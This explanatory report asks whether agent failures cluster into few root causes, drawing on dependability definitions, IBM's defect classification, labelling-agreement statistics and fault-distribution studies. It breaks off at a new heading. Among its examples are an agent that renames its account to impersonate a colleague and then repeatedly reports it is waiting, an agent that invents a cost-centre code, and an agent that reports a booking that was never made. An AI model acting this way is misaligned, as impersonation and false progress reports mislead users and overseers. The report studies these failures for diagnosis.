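# Do failures of deployed AI agents cluster into a small number of root causes?

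## What counts as a fault, a failure and a root cause in an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model (a program that takes in text and produces text) together with the software and tools that let it carry out a task over many steps. Companies use agents to write code, handle customer requests, manage files and search the web. Their failures vary widely. One agent repeats the same step until its budget runs out, and another reports a booking that does not exist. If a few underlying causes produced most of these failures, developers and people working on agent safety could concentrate on those causes. Whether a few causes do explain most failures depends partly on what counts as a cause. Engineers who study computer dependability developed terms for this long before language models existed, and most of those terms also apply to agents.

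### The parts of an agent

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a guide by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an agent that submits receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, picks a category and submits the expense through the employer's system. If the system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent might stop and ask whether to fetch the expense policy before trying again. The agent works in a loop of planning, acting, looking at the result and adjusting, which a chatbot does not have.

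Seven things shape how a run like this goes. The first is the model, which reads and decides but can do little by itself. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, describes a bare model as having no memory between calls and no loop; it can request a tool, but other software has to run it. The second is training, the process that gave the model its knowledge and habits before deployment. In one common form of training, the model attempts many tasks, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model towards higher scores.

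Instructions are the user's request and the system prompt, which is standing text from the developer, such as a rule never to submit an expense without confirmation. Scaffolding is the software around the model. It assembles the model's input at each step, passes on its tool calls, stores information it may need later and determines when the agent stops. Tools are the services the agent can call, here the expense system. The environment is where the agent runs, including the files, websites and accounts it can reach. The user requests the work and bears the consequences of the result.

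Writers disagree about what to call the layer around the model. Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for the prompts, tool descriptions and memory handling, and "harness" for the loop that runs the model, but says that usage has not settled. Anthropic's guide uses "harness" for the instructions and guardrails, while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms for the system that lets a model act. Here "scaffolding" means the software, and the text of the instructions counts separately. Because a badly worded system prompt is a harness problem under one of these definitions and an instruction problem under another, two studies of identical failures could attribute different shares of them to "the harness".

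Investigators learn most of what they know about a failed run from its trace, the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results. Anthropic distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A trace can be misleading about the outcome, as when a flight-booking agent ends by reporting a successful booking but the airline's database holds no reservation.

### Fault, error and failure

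*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error", so identifying one requires someone's judgment.

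Suppose the expense system requires a cost-centre code with every claim, and the agent, having none, makes one up. The fault is plausibly a tendency, learned in training, to fill a blank with something that looks right. It can lie dormant for months, since most forms leave no such blank, and becomes active only when it produces an error. The error is the false code, which is now in the agent's working text as though somebody had supplied it. The failure is that the claim is never reimbursed.

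Many errors don't lead to failure. The expense system may reject the code, and the agent may then look up the right one, so the user gets paid without hearing about the error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) apply the three terms to agents and distinguish errors from failures in the same way. They classify a malformed call from which the agent recovers as a task error, and an unauthorised disclosure as a safety failure even if the final answer is perfect.

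Avižienis and colleagues point out that when one system fails, its failure is an external fault for any system that relies on it. If a full disk brings down the expense service, the company that runs the service counts this as a failure, while for the agent it is an external fault. A failed tool call therefore does not by itself mean that the agent has failed, and "the tool failed" is incomplete unless the reader knows which system's boundary the speaker means.

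Avižienis and colleagues decide whether a service has failed by comparing it with the system's function, meaning what people need from it, rather than with the written description of that function. A system can follow its description exactly and still be useless to its users, in which case the fault is in the description. They accept that failures judged this way can be "subjective and disputable".

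Anthropic gives examples of both kinds of dispute. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of test tasks for agents, found tasks that ask for a script without saying where to save it, although the automatic tests look for it at one particular path, so an agent that follows the instructions correctly can still fail. In another test, about booking a flight, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written, but Anthropic judged its solution better for the user than the expected one. A count of failures based only on test results includes both cases.

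### Symptom and root cause

A symptom is what an observer sees when a run goes wrong. A root cause is a fault whose removal would have prevented the failure. The two can differ greatly, as in a run that Wang and colleagues describe from a simulated software company. The agent needs the location of a code repository from a colleague named Alex Turner. It renames the chat account it is using to "Alex Turner", asks a different colleague, and then reports for 81 turns that it is still waiting for a reply. Adding a time limit would treat the symptom, endless waiting, but the agent would then just fail sooner, with the repository still not copied and the account still under the wrong name.

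The definition allows a failure to have more than one root cause. Avižienis and colleagues observe that later examination often traces system failures to several coexisting faults. In 34 of 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues found a second, causally independent fault that also led to the failure. A language model did the labelling and no one has checked its labels against human ones, so the exact figure is tentative. Still, a scheme that allows one cause per run would omit a fault in roughly a third of these runs.

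### One failed tool call, three different faults

In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) use a failed tool call to show that different faults can produce the same symptom. In each of their three cases, applied here to the expense agent, the call to submit the hotel bill fails and no claim reaches the accounts department.

- The agent invented an argument, the made-up cost-centre code. (An argument is a value that a tool needs in order to run.)
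- The agent sent a perfectly good request, but the expense service was down.
- The service answered with a malformed reply, say one cut off halfway, and nothing on the agent's side checked the reply before using it.

Software can make these cases look even more alike than they are. A proposal for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, lists both API failures (an API is the interface through which one program calls another) and invalid inputs as "tool execution errors", and a tool reports either with the same flag. Counting flags therefore puts both in one class. To tell an outage from an invented code, an analyst would have to read the messages that come with the flags, and probably the steps before the call as well.

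The repairs have little in common. For the invented code, a developer could train the model to look codes up or ask for them, or could make the form accept only codes from a list. None of these repairs helps with an outage, when the agent should wait and retry, switch to another service or tell the user. Retrying doesn't fix the invented code, because the agent will submit the same code again. For the malformed reply, the service's owner could fix the reply, or the agent's developer could add the missing check. Either repair might have prevented this failure, so both faults qualify as root causes.

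Four classes of fault cover these cases and most others:

- A specification fault is a defect in the instructions, whether they come from the user, the system prompt or a role description.
- A training fault is a defect in what the model learned, either an ability it lacks or a tendency nobody wanted.
- A scaffolding fault is a defect in the software around the model, such as lost context or a broken tool connection that the developer controls.
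- An external fault is a defect in a service or environment that the developer does not control.

The outage is an external fault, and the malformed reply combines an external fault with a scaffolding fault. The invented code looks like a training fault, but if the tool's description never mentions where codes come from, the instructions are also at fault. Telling these apart usually requires a rerun with one part changed. The outage may also involve an internal fault, since Avižienis and colleagues hold that an external fault can do harm only where some internal weakness lets it in. An agent that retried an hour later would have filed the claim, so a strict reviewer might record the missing retry as a scaffolding fault. Whether that is right depends on what one thinks the developer should have provided for, which cannot be determined from the trace.

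Wang and colleagues use "specification" for a task brief that was already defective when the agent received it. Writers on AI safety often use it instead for the training objective, the reward that training pushes the model to increase. A defective objective shapes the model and so affects every agent that runs on it, whereas a defective brief affects one deployment and its owner can quickly rewrite it. In this report, "specification" always means the brief, and a defect in the objective counts as a source of training faults.

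### Three claims inside one question

The claim that agent failures cluster into a small number of root causes can mean that a few classes contain most failures, that a few classes are enough to describe every failure, or that one repair removes many failures. People easily confuse these three claims, but one can be true while another is false.

The vocabulary claim is the easiest to satisfy, because "inside the agent" and "outside the agent" cover every possible failure, though these categories don't help anyone fix one. How many classes a scheme has depends on how many distinctions its designers draw. Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, such as internal or external and malicious or not. That would allow 256 combinations, of which they consider 31 likely. Li and colleagues' scheme covers 68 of 69 failures from later papers, but it has 65 types, which is not a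 small number. Its three most common types account for 47.7% of the failures from public bug reports. This is decent support for the claim about counts, although one of the three is a general label for cases with too little evidence to be more specific.

The number of failures in a category doesn't show how many repairs they need. Outages could be the largest category and still involve hundreds of unrelated services, each with its own fault. Conversely, one missing check on replies might cause a wrong amount in one run, a duplicate claim in another and an endless loop in a third. An annotator who classifies by symptom would put these in three categories, although a single repair would prevent them all. Avižienis and colleagues note that faults with a common cause generally produce similar errors but sometimes distinct ones, and that independent faults can produce errors that look the same.

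The three claims therefore need different evidence. A tally of labelled failures can support the claim about counts. Testing the vocabulary claim requires applying a fixed list of classes to failures that its designers had not seen. The repair claim matters most to a developer and is the hardest to establish, because it requires making a repair and rerunning the tasks that failed.

### How far two labellers agree

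All of this rests on labels, and labels are worth little if two people who read the same trace choose different ones. The obvious measure is the share of cases on which they agree, but they would agree on some cases even if they guessed. Cohen's kappa, which Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for that. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give it as

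$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Suppose two engineers label the same 100 failed runs, and each labels half of them "inside" and half "outside". If they chose by coin toss, both would write "inside" on about 25 runs and both would write "outside" on about 25, so chance agreement is 50%. If they actually agree on 80 runs, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means their agreement is 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

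Chance agreement rises when one label dominates. If both engineers label 90 of the 100 runs "inside", chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the same 80% agreement gives a kappa of about −0.11. With these numbers, there is no run that both engineers labelled "outside". *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* has a milder example, in which two observers agree on 68% of subjects, no more than expected by chance.

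When a few classes hold most of the failures, labellers often agree by chance, so raw agreement overstates how reliable their labels are. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it measures only consistency. Two engineers who both mislabel the same outages as invented arguments will score as well as two who label them correctly.

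## How software engineers classify defects

Software engineers have classified defects for decades without agreeing on a scheme. *The landscape of software failure cause models* (Feinbube, Tröger and Polze, 2016) identifies 156 papers that each present a model of why software fails. One of the best-known schemes is IBM's *Orthogonal Defect Classification* (Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues, 1992), usually called ODC. "Orthogonal" means that the classes should not overlap. ODC is a method for learning from ordinary bug records which part of a development process is going wrong. Its aim was to produce a short list of places where a repair would prevent many defects, which is roughly what people now want from studying agent failures.

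### What engineers record

Chillarege's *ODC for Process Measurement, Analysis and Control* defines a defect as a change the product needs, whether or not anyone has made it. This is close to a fault in the dependability sense, but corrections are easier to count than faults because they usually leave a record.

In its training slides on a later version of ODC, IBM has the person who finds a defect and the person who fixes it record different attributes, because they know different things. The tester records the activity that exposed the defect (such as a code inspection or system test), the trigger, and the impact on the customer. The developer who fixes it records the correction's target (such as design or code), its type, a qualifier for whether something was missing or incorrect, the source of the faulty part, and the part's age. In *Software Quality Engineering*, Tian (2005) classifies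 trigger and impact as a view of the failure, and type as a view of the fault.

The type describes the correction. The 1992 version has eight:

- Function: a capability is missing or wrong, and putting it right requires a formal design change.
- Interface: components, modules or device drivers communicate incorrectly.
- Checking: the program fails to validate data before using it.
- Assignment: a few lines are wrong, such as a variable with a bad starting value.
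- Algorithm: a procedure gives wrong results or wastes time, and a developer can rewrite it without changing the design.
- Timing/serialization: the program mismanages shared or real-time resources.
- Build/package/merge: someone made a mistake in version control or in assembling the product.
- Documentation: a publication or maintenance note is wrong.

A trigger is the condition that lets a defect surface. A missing check can stay hidden for years until the system has to recover from a crash, or until a customer runs it on new hardware. The type would be "checking" in both cases, but the triggers would differ. Types give information about development and triggers about testing. If the defects customers find have very different triggers from those found in system test, the tests probably leave out conditions that customers encounter.

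In IBM's data on its MVS operating system, boundary conditions (values at the edge of what the program allows) were the most common trigger for a class of memory-corrupting bugs. Timing triggered only 12.4% of them, though engineers had commonly believed it was the main trigger, which would have justified testing on many hardware configurations. Chillarege and colleagues concluded that inspecting the code for boundary conditions would find more of these bugs for the same money or less.

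### How a shift in types points to a failing stage

Each type of correction repairs the work of a particular stage. If developers have to change the design, the design work was wrong, whether a reviewer noticed the defect in the first month or a customer noticed it after release. A wrong starting value normally comes from a coding mistake.

Each type of defect should therefore be most common at certain stages of development. If design comes before coding, reviewers should catch most function defects early. Assignment defects should peak in unit testing, when developers test pieces separately, and interface defects should peak when developers join the pieces. Timing defects tend to appear late, once the product runs on real hardware.

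Suppose a project has the following record, with invented numbers. The last column shows what the organisation expects based on earlier projects.

| Stage | Defects found | Function defects | Share | Expected share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Design review | 40 | 20 | 50% | 50% |
| Function test | 60 | 6 | 10% | 20% |
| System test | 50 | 20 | 40% | 5% |

System test should have found two or three function defects, but it found 20. A manager who looked only at totals might miss this and think the product was settling down, because the total fell from 60 to 50 in the last stage. Chillarege and colleagues interpret a high-low-high sequence like this one to mean that the design still has problems and that function test probably did a poor job of finding them. The sensible response is to rework function test and review the design again, because more system testing would find the same kind of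 defects late and at greater cost.

"High" and "low" depend on the organisation, and it takes time to learn what is normal there. Chillarege and colleagues suggest that until then, developers can still use the direction of change from one stage to the next.

Chillarege describes a similar real case, a component of an operating system in which testing found about 800 defects over four periods of 200 days. Function defects made up 10% to 20% of the total in the first period, then 25%, 30% and finally 50%. Almost half of the defects appeared in the last period, when the product should have been nearly stable. Chillarege argues that the change in defect types would have given a warning well before the number of defects jumped.

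That may be right, but the researchers chose this project because they already knew it had gone badly. They would also have needed to label healthy projects to learn how often the same signal appears in them. The defect types also pointed only to the design stage. It took a post-mortem to find problems much closer to root causes than the type "function": the project had slipped by several releases, key people had left, and the requirements had kept changing under the new staff.

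### Root cause analysis and the IEEE standard

The older way to find such causes is to study defects one at a time. In IBM's Defect Prevention Process, a team that knows the product discusses a defect, identifies its root cause and changes something to prevent it from recurring. Chillarege accepts that this works well and is worth the considerable effort, but compares using it on a large project to studying the ocean floor with a microscope. Recording a defect in ODC takes from under a minute to four minutes. Chillarege and colleagues propose combining the two methods, using ODC to find where defects are concentrated and having the team examine those defects.

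*Learning from Past Mistakes* (Goruslu, 2026) describes a classification of 374 defects at a large software company. The engineers who fixed the defects wrote down the root cause and the correction for each one. A language model then helped sort these records, first by how the system failed and then by the human error behind the failure, and people reviewed the results. The human share of the work took 100 to 150 hours, or about 16 to 24 minutes per defect.

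Engineers then received private feedback on the mistakes they made most often. Among the 19 with enough data, defects per completed task fell from 0.42 to 0.34, and those of the targeted kinds fell from 0.22 to 0.14. This is weak evidence that the classification helped, because there was no control group, the company changed its reviews at the same time, and an error that someone has recently made unusually often tends to become rarer anyway.

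The IEEE 1044 standard is broader than ODC's defect type. According to *Defect Classification and Defect Types Revisited*, it covers the activity and phase in which a defect was detected, its suspected cause, its type, and the document or other artefact it came from. Published accounts of the standard's use are rare.

The "suspected cause" is the biggest difference from ODC. An engineer can record one before the defect is fixed, but can assign an ODC type only afterward. The suspicion may be wrong, and Chillarege and colleagues designed ODC largely to avoid depending on suspicions.

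### Few classes, by design

Chillarege and colleagues set conditions for a usable scheme. It should have few classes, because people make fewer mistakes when they choose from a short list. No defect should fit two classes. Together, the classes should cover the whole development process, and each should mean the same thing at every stage and for every product.

A defect's label should also follow from the correction. Many schemes ask programmers where a defect entered the product, and Chillarege and colleagues object that this produces an opinion survey. A programmer who has just added a missing check knows that it was missing. It is much harder to say whether a vague design or rushed work caused the omission, and the answer would depend on who was asked.

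The number of defect types in ODC is a design decision. ODC began with five types and grew to eight as IBM moved from a proof of concept to large products, which needed types for concurrency and build mistakes. A later version has seven. The fact that eight types can cover all the defects in a product therefore supports only the vocabulary claim.

Some researchers don't think one scheme should fit every product. Holling, Méndez Fernández and Pretschner (2016), in *A Field Study on the Elicitation and Classification of Defects*, point out that a defect that is critical in one project may not matter in another. They start with two families, technical and process-related, and build the finer classes from interviews at each company. That probably gives each company more useful classes but makes it harder to compare companies or combine their defect counts.

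### How consistently people apply the labels

Chillarege and colleagues expected labels based on how a defect was corrected to be accurate, but they argued this mostly from the scheme's design. In *The Repeatability of Code Defect Classifications*, El Emam and Wieczorek (1998) tested a version of the scheme at a German company that was developing a data analysis program of about 30,000 lines. Two inspectors read the code separately, and each labelled the defects they found before meeting to compare notes. They chose from eleven types. The company had dropped timing and algorithm, which hardly applied to this program, and added others such as naming conventions.

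Two pairs of inspectors, drawn from three people, logged 605 defects. Their classifications could be compared only for defects that both members of a pair had found, which were 99 of the 432 in the first set and 41 of the 173 in the second. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.66 for the first set and 0.82 for the second. El Emam and Wieczorek count anything above 0.6 as good and above 0.75 as excellent. Developers said they had trouble telling "data" defects from "assignment" defects, and merging the two categories raised the first kappa to 0.73 and left the second unchanged.

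These results are good, but defects that two people notice independently may be the easiest to label. El Emam and Wieczorek tried to allow for this by simulating labels for the other defects, and kappa almost never fell as low as 0.6. But the simulation assumed that an inspector would mislabel those defects in much the same way as the ones both people noticed, which may not be true. The inspectors also chose their labels before anyone had corrected the defects, so the study tests ODC's categories more than its rule about reading them from the fix.

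In *Exploring Feasibility of Software Defects Orthogonal Classification*, Falessi and Cantone gave 112 second-year students six hours of training, then asked them to classify the defects in 24 short pieces of code. Each piece had one planted defect and comments showing the correction. On average, the most common label for a defect received 69% of the answers. The figure was 83% for checking defects but only 48% for algorithm defects.

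On average, two students gave the same defect different labels 43% of the time. That corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.5 if the students used the six available types about equally often. Students could give two labels or none when they were unsure, but they gave exactly one in 97% of cases.

Falessi and Cantone also describe an earlier experiment by Henningsson and Wohlin (2004), in which eight people labelled 30 defects from a repository. All eight had at least a master's degree but little experience of classifying defects. The results suggested that the labels depended on who assigned them, unlike in the German company.

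Agreement is lower still for some of ODC's other attributes. Shape of Code, a blog about software engineering data, analysed labels from five people who judged the impact of 962 defects in the Compendium project and 675 in Mozilla. The 95% interval for kappa was 0.26 to 0.29 for Compendium and 0.28 to 0.33 for Mozilla. Judging impact requires knowing how a defect affects users, which outsiders often don't know.

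Goruslu's study has the best figures on labelling agreement. A senior manager who had not helped design the classes relabelled 55 of the defects without seeing the original labels. The manager agreed with the original labels on failure type in 85% of cases (kappa 0.84) and on origin, meaning the human error and the stage where it happened, in 80% (kappa 0.76). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is close to raw agreement for failure types because the failures are spread over eleven types, so two labels would match by chance only about one time in ten.

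The origin labels record where a defect entered, a kind of judgment that Chillarege and colleagues distrusted. A kappa of 0.76 suggests that they were too pessimistic, at least about people who work in the same company. Most of the disagreements were between neighbouring classes, such as back-end code and database work. However, every record in the sample already contained a root cause written by the engineer who had fixed the defect. If the manager relied on those notes, the test measured only whether two people put the same diagnosis into the same class. Reaching the same diagnosis from the failure alone would be a different and probably harder test.

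In these experiments, people who knew the product agreed more than people who didn't. The schemes and agreement measures vary too much to show how much of the difference comes from knowing the product. Still, outside labellers working on unfamiliar failures will probably produce results closer to the students' than to the manager's.

### Bug reports that are not bugs

Labellers can also agree perfectly on how to classify records that should not be in the sample. In *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013) manually reviewed more than 7,000 issue reports from five open-source projects. They found that 33.8% of the reports filed as bugs were actually something else, such as feature requests, documentation updates or internal code cleanup. On average, 39% of the files marked as defective had never had a bug.

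Goruslu found fewer such cases. Two of the records were not defects, and nobody could reproduce six others. Another 12 came from mistakes in the tests and five from user mistakes. But the sample included only resolved defects for which an engineer had described a root cause and a fix, which would have excluded most of the doubtful reports. Raw failure logs from agents are not filtered this way, and the Terminal-Bench audit showed that an agent can fail a test because the test is wrong.

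### Applying ODC to an agent defect

Engineers have extended ODC beyond conventional programs. *Robot Orthogonal Defect Classification* adapts it to the development of mobile robots. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) uses ODC's defect types to compare human-written functions with AI-written ones. An AI-written function is still ordinary code that a developer can correct line by line, but an agent's behaviour comes partly from a model that nobody wrote line by line.

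The attributes that a tester records are easy to apply to the expense agent that made up a cost-centre code. The activity is ordinary use by a customer, the trigger is a required field for which the agent had no value, and the impact is an unpaid claim.

Triggers may be easier to record for agents than for other software, because the trace preserves the conditions of the run. *Test and Development Process Retrospective* (Chillarege and Prasad, 2002) found that triggers were easier to recover from old test logs than ODC's other attributes. For agents, IBM's list of triggers would need additions such as missing information, conflicting instructions or a very long conversation. A developer could then compare the triggers that occur in tests with those that occur in real use. If missing information triggers a fifth of customers' failures and no test includes it, the developer can add tests that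 do, without knowing where the fault lies.

The trouble starts with the correction. At least three changes might stop the agent from inventing codes, and each produces a different entry.

| Attribute | Explain in the tool description where codes come from | Reject codes that are not on the company's list | Retrain the model to ask when it has no code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Instructions | Scaffolding | Model weights |
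| Type | Documentation or interface | Checking | No clear type |
| Qualifier | Missing | Missing | Unclear |
| Source | The agent's developer | The agent's developer | Usually the company that trained the model |

The first column already comes close to breaking the rule against overlap. IBM meant "documentation" to cover text that people read. A tool description is also text, but the agent acts on it, so a mistake in it has the effect of an interface defect. A new class for instructions would solve this fairly easily.

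The last column is a more serious problem. ODC takes a defect's type from the meaning of its correction, but retraining corrects a model by changing its weights, the numbers inside it that training adjusts, and can change a very large number of them at once. A developer who compares the old weights with the new ones can't tell whether the change amounts to adding a missing check or correcting a wrong value.

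The method can still work when no line of code is faulty. Two of Goruslu's examples are a screen notification that never appeared because a setting was 1 instead of 0, and a search that failed because someone had installed a database without its search component. The code was fine in both cases, but the engineer could say exactly what had to change. In *An Exploratory Study of Bug-Introducing Changes*, Schulte, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues use the term "extrinsic bugs" for bugs that originate outside a project's own code, and give dependencies and changed requirements as typical sources. In the hand-checked data they used, from the Nova and Elasticsearch projects, 17 of 116 bugs were extrinsic. When a company builds an agent on someone else's model, a training fault in that model is similarly outside the company's own code.

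One way to keep using the method is to record the change to the training process instead of the change to the weights. The developer might add examples in which the agent asks for a missing code, and enter "training data, missing". People can read and count that entry, but it is less certain than an ordinary ODC label. Adding examples may fail to remove the tendency, or may make the agent ask needless questions elsewhere. The entry therefore describes an attempted correction until someone reruns the failed tasks on the new model.

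A label based on the fix also depends on who does the fixing. IBM's developers could change the design as well as the code, so the correction usually gave some indication of where the problem was. A company that rents its model from a supplier often can't retrain it. It will add a check to the scaffolding to reject invented codes and record the defect as a missing check, even if the model's training caused it to invent them. The supplier might record the same failure as a gap in the training data. If researchers collected ODC records from a hundred such companies, they would find very few training faults, mainly because hardly any of the companies could repair one.

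The expected profile is also harder to carry over. ODC compares the mix of defect types with what is normal for each stage, which assumes that the product matures from one stage to the next. An agent's developer may switch to a new model halfway through the project, which will remove some failures and introduce others. The mix would then shift for a reason unrelated to how well the developer designed or tested the agent. The developer would have to record the model version with every defect and start a new baseline after each switch, which leaves less data for each baseline.

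## How far software defects concentrate in a few causes

Defect counts are nearly always uneven, and software engineers often summarise this as an 80/20 rule. The University of Washington's *Bohem/Basili rules of thumb*, a course page based on a 2001 article by Boehm and Basili, lists two such rules. About 80% of defects come from 20% of the modules (self-contained units of a program), and about 80% of avoidable rework comes from 20% of the defects. Neither rule is about causes, so both could hold even if every defect in a system had a different cause.

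Defects can concentrate by module, when a few parts of the program contain most of them, or by cause, when many of them result from the same few mistakes. Failures can also concentrate by defect, when a few defects produce most of the failures that users experience. The claim about agents concerns causes, but the best-known evidence from software engineering concerns modules.

### Concentration by module

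Fenton and Ohlsson (2000), in *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, studied two releases of a large telephone switching system. They randomly sampled 140 new or modified modules from one release and 246 from the other, and counted the faults found before and after release. In the earlier release, the 20% of modules with the most pre-release faults contained 60% of them, and the share was almost the same in the later release. Just 10% of the modules contained all of the faults found after release in one case and 80% in the other.

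The 20% of modules with 60% of the faults made up only 30% of the code, so size alone doesn't explain why they had so many. The stronger concentration after release may be partly due to the small number of faults. Ten faults can affect at most ten modules, so in a system of 100 modules they will always be in 10% of the modules or fewer, even if they are distributed at random.

Two later studies repeated the analysis. *A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems* (Andersson and Runeson, 2007) used three projects developing consumer telecommunications products. *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić, 2013) used five releases of Ericsson's software for mobile switching centres, each with 1,523 to 5,369 faults.

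| Study | Pre-release faults in the worst 20% of modules | Those modules' share of the code | Post-release faults in the worst 20% of modules |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fenton and Ohlsson | 60% | 30% | 80–100% (worst 10%) |
| Andersson and Runeson | 63–70% | 25–39% | 80–88% |
| Galinac Grbac and colleagues | 63–80% | 23–32% | 58–81% |

The pre-release figures vary little across three studies and more than a decade, although all the systems come from telecommunications. If anything, Galinac Grbac and colleagues understate the concentration, because they included only modules with at least one reported fault. Counting modules without faults would make the faulty ones a smaller share of the total.

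The studies disagree about whether modules with many faults before release also have many afterwards. In Fenton and Ohlsson's two releases, modules with no faults after release had contained 93% and 77% of the pre-release faults. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, suggest that engineers may have tested these modules so thoroughly that few faults remained, and hardly tested the modules that seemed to have few faults. But the corresponding figures were 13% to 36% in the first replication and 2% to 26% in the second, so modules with more faults before release usually had more afterwards too. Differences in testing effort might explain the disagreement, but none of the three studies had data on testing effort.

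The number of faults reported in a file depends on use as well as testing. *Non-trivial data analysis using coding agents* (*Shape of Code*, 2026) makes this point in revisiting data on which files developers changed to fix reported faults in 100 GitHub projects. Users determine which code runs and what input it gets, so a file with many reported faults may be badly written or may just contain a popular feature.

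### Concentration by defect

Adams (1984), in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, studied whether IBM customers should install corrections for defects that haven't yet affected them. Corrections sometimes introduce new errors, so installing one is worthwhile only if the old defect would have caused enough problems. Adams assumed that each defect causes failures at random times but at its own rate, and estimated the rates from service records for nine IBM products.

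The rates differed enormously. About a third of the defects would each cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of use. Only about 2% would do so more often than once in 50 years. If $N$ customers each run a program for $t$ years, and a defect causes a failure every $m$ years on average, then

$$\text{expected failures} = \frac{N \times t}{m}$$

Suppose 1,000 customers use a program for one year. A defect that causes a failure once every 50 years of use, on average, will produce about 20 failures, and one that causes a failure once every 5,000 years will produce about 0.2. If the program has two defects of the first kind and 33 of the second, the two frequent defects will produce about 40 failures in total and the 33 rare ones fewer than seven.

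Adams concluded that most of the benefit comes from removing a small number of high-rate defects, which customers tend to encounter early in a product's life. Once the code had been in use for hundreds of months, the typical customer was better off waiting for a problem to occur before installing the fix.

This result is encouraging for developers, because a few repairs can prevent most failures. But each repair removes one defect, and nothing in Adams's analysis suggests that the defects that cause failures most often have a common origin. One might be a typing mistake in one module, and another a misunderstood requirement in a different module.

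### Why a faulty module is not a cause

Suppose 80 of a payroll program's 100 faults are in the two modules that calculate tax. One developer's misreading of the tax rules might have caused all 80. They might equally be a mix of typos, missing checks and outdated tables that happen to be in the same complicated part of the program. The two modules contain the same number of faults in both cases, but teaching the developer the tax rules would help only in the first.

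Conversely, one mistake can cause faults that are spread across many modules. If one team writes distances in miles and everyone else assumes kilometres, the mistake may produce one fault in each of 30 modules. A count by module would show no concentration, even though a single line in a shared document would have prevented all 30 faults.

The way companies keep records can hide such patterns. In the Ericsson data, engineers filed a separate trouble report for each location that needed correcting, so a misunderstanding that affected five modules counted as five faults. Galinac Grbac and colleagues also removed duplicate reports, so a fault that caused 50 failures counted once. Both choices are sensible for studying modules, but they mean that nobody can use these counts to find out whether failures concentrate in a few defects or a few causes.

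Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova (2009) studied two large projects in *Common Trends in Software Fault and Failure Data* and found that individual failures often resulted from several faults in different parts of the system. A failure therefore may not be traceable to a single module.

### Concentration by cause

*Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) is a much smaller study, but the closest to the question about agents. It examined errors that engineers found while integrating and testing the software of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Of these, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo were safety-related, meaning they could have had significant or catastrophic effects.

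Lutz traced each error back in three steps, from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and from there to the flaw in the development process that made the mistake likely. There were four main kinds of program fault:

- Behavioural faults, where the software did something other than what the requirements called for. These were 52% of the safety-related errors on Voyager and 47% on Galileo.
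- Operating faults, where a necessary operation was missing, often a check that incoming data was reasonable.
- Conditional faults, nearly always a wrong value for a condition or limit.
- Interface faults, where the software interacted incorrectly with another component.

The human mistakes were less varied. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between development teams and others, often between software developers and systems engineers. The other three kinds of fault came mainly from failures to recognise or understand a requirement. The requirement was missing in nearly half of the safety-related errors of this sort.

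This is evidence that varied faults can share a few causes, since four kinds of fault trace mostly to two kinds of mistake. It is weaker evidence that a few repairs would be enough, because "missing requirement" is a single class of mistake, but writing down one missing requirement does not supply the others. Lutz recommended changes that might prevent many errors at once, such as more informal communication between teams and explicit requirements for handling bad input. Testing whether these changes work would require a later project to adopt them and count its errors.

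Lutz's sample also favours requirements errors, because it consists of errors that survived until integration and system testing, by which time earlier tests should have removed many ordinary coding mistakes. Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova, whose data were not limited to safety-related errors, found that coding faults were common, along with requirements faults and data problems.

NASA engineers have continued to report results like Lutz's. In an improvement exercise on spacecraft software (NASA, 2013), the team traced most of 130 root causes to a poor understanding of the requirements and design of a function or interface, rather than to coding errors. In a set of aerospace software errors that NASA analysed, 40% came from missing code, which fits with missing requirements. NASA (2026) reports that software hazards have consistent causes across programmes and recommends concentrating safety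 checks on those causes.

These reports make the pattern more believable, but they come from one organisation with a long tradition of looking for requirements problems. "Inadequate understanding" is also a very broad label. Most programming mistakes involve somebody who didn't understand something, so reviewers who look for a misunderstanding will usually find one.

### The most common defects need not be the most dangerous

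Lutz found that safety-related errors more often came from inadequate requirements, while other errors more often came from the design phase. A manager who counted all errors together could spend the safety budget on design reviews and leave the more dangerous problems unfixed.

Severity also depended on the kind of fault. Conditional faults had a 73% chance of being safety-related, which makes sense because a wrong limit in a spacecraft's control decision can turn something off at the wrong moment. Such a fault may be a single wrong number, and a count of faults weights it the same as a mislabelled field on a screen.

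Adams's ranking has a similar limitation because it measures how often defects cause failures but not how much harm each failure does. A defect that causes a failure once every 5,000 years on average is negligible for one customer, but across 10,000 installations it will cause about two failures a year. If each failure erases records, the defect may deserve attention before a frequent one that only makes a screen flicker. Rare faults will add up in the same way for an AI agent that many people use.

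### Failures of machine learning software

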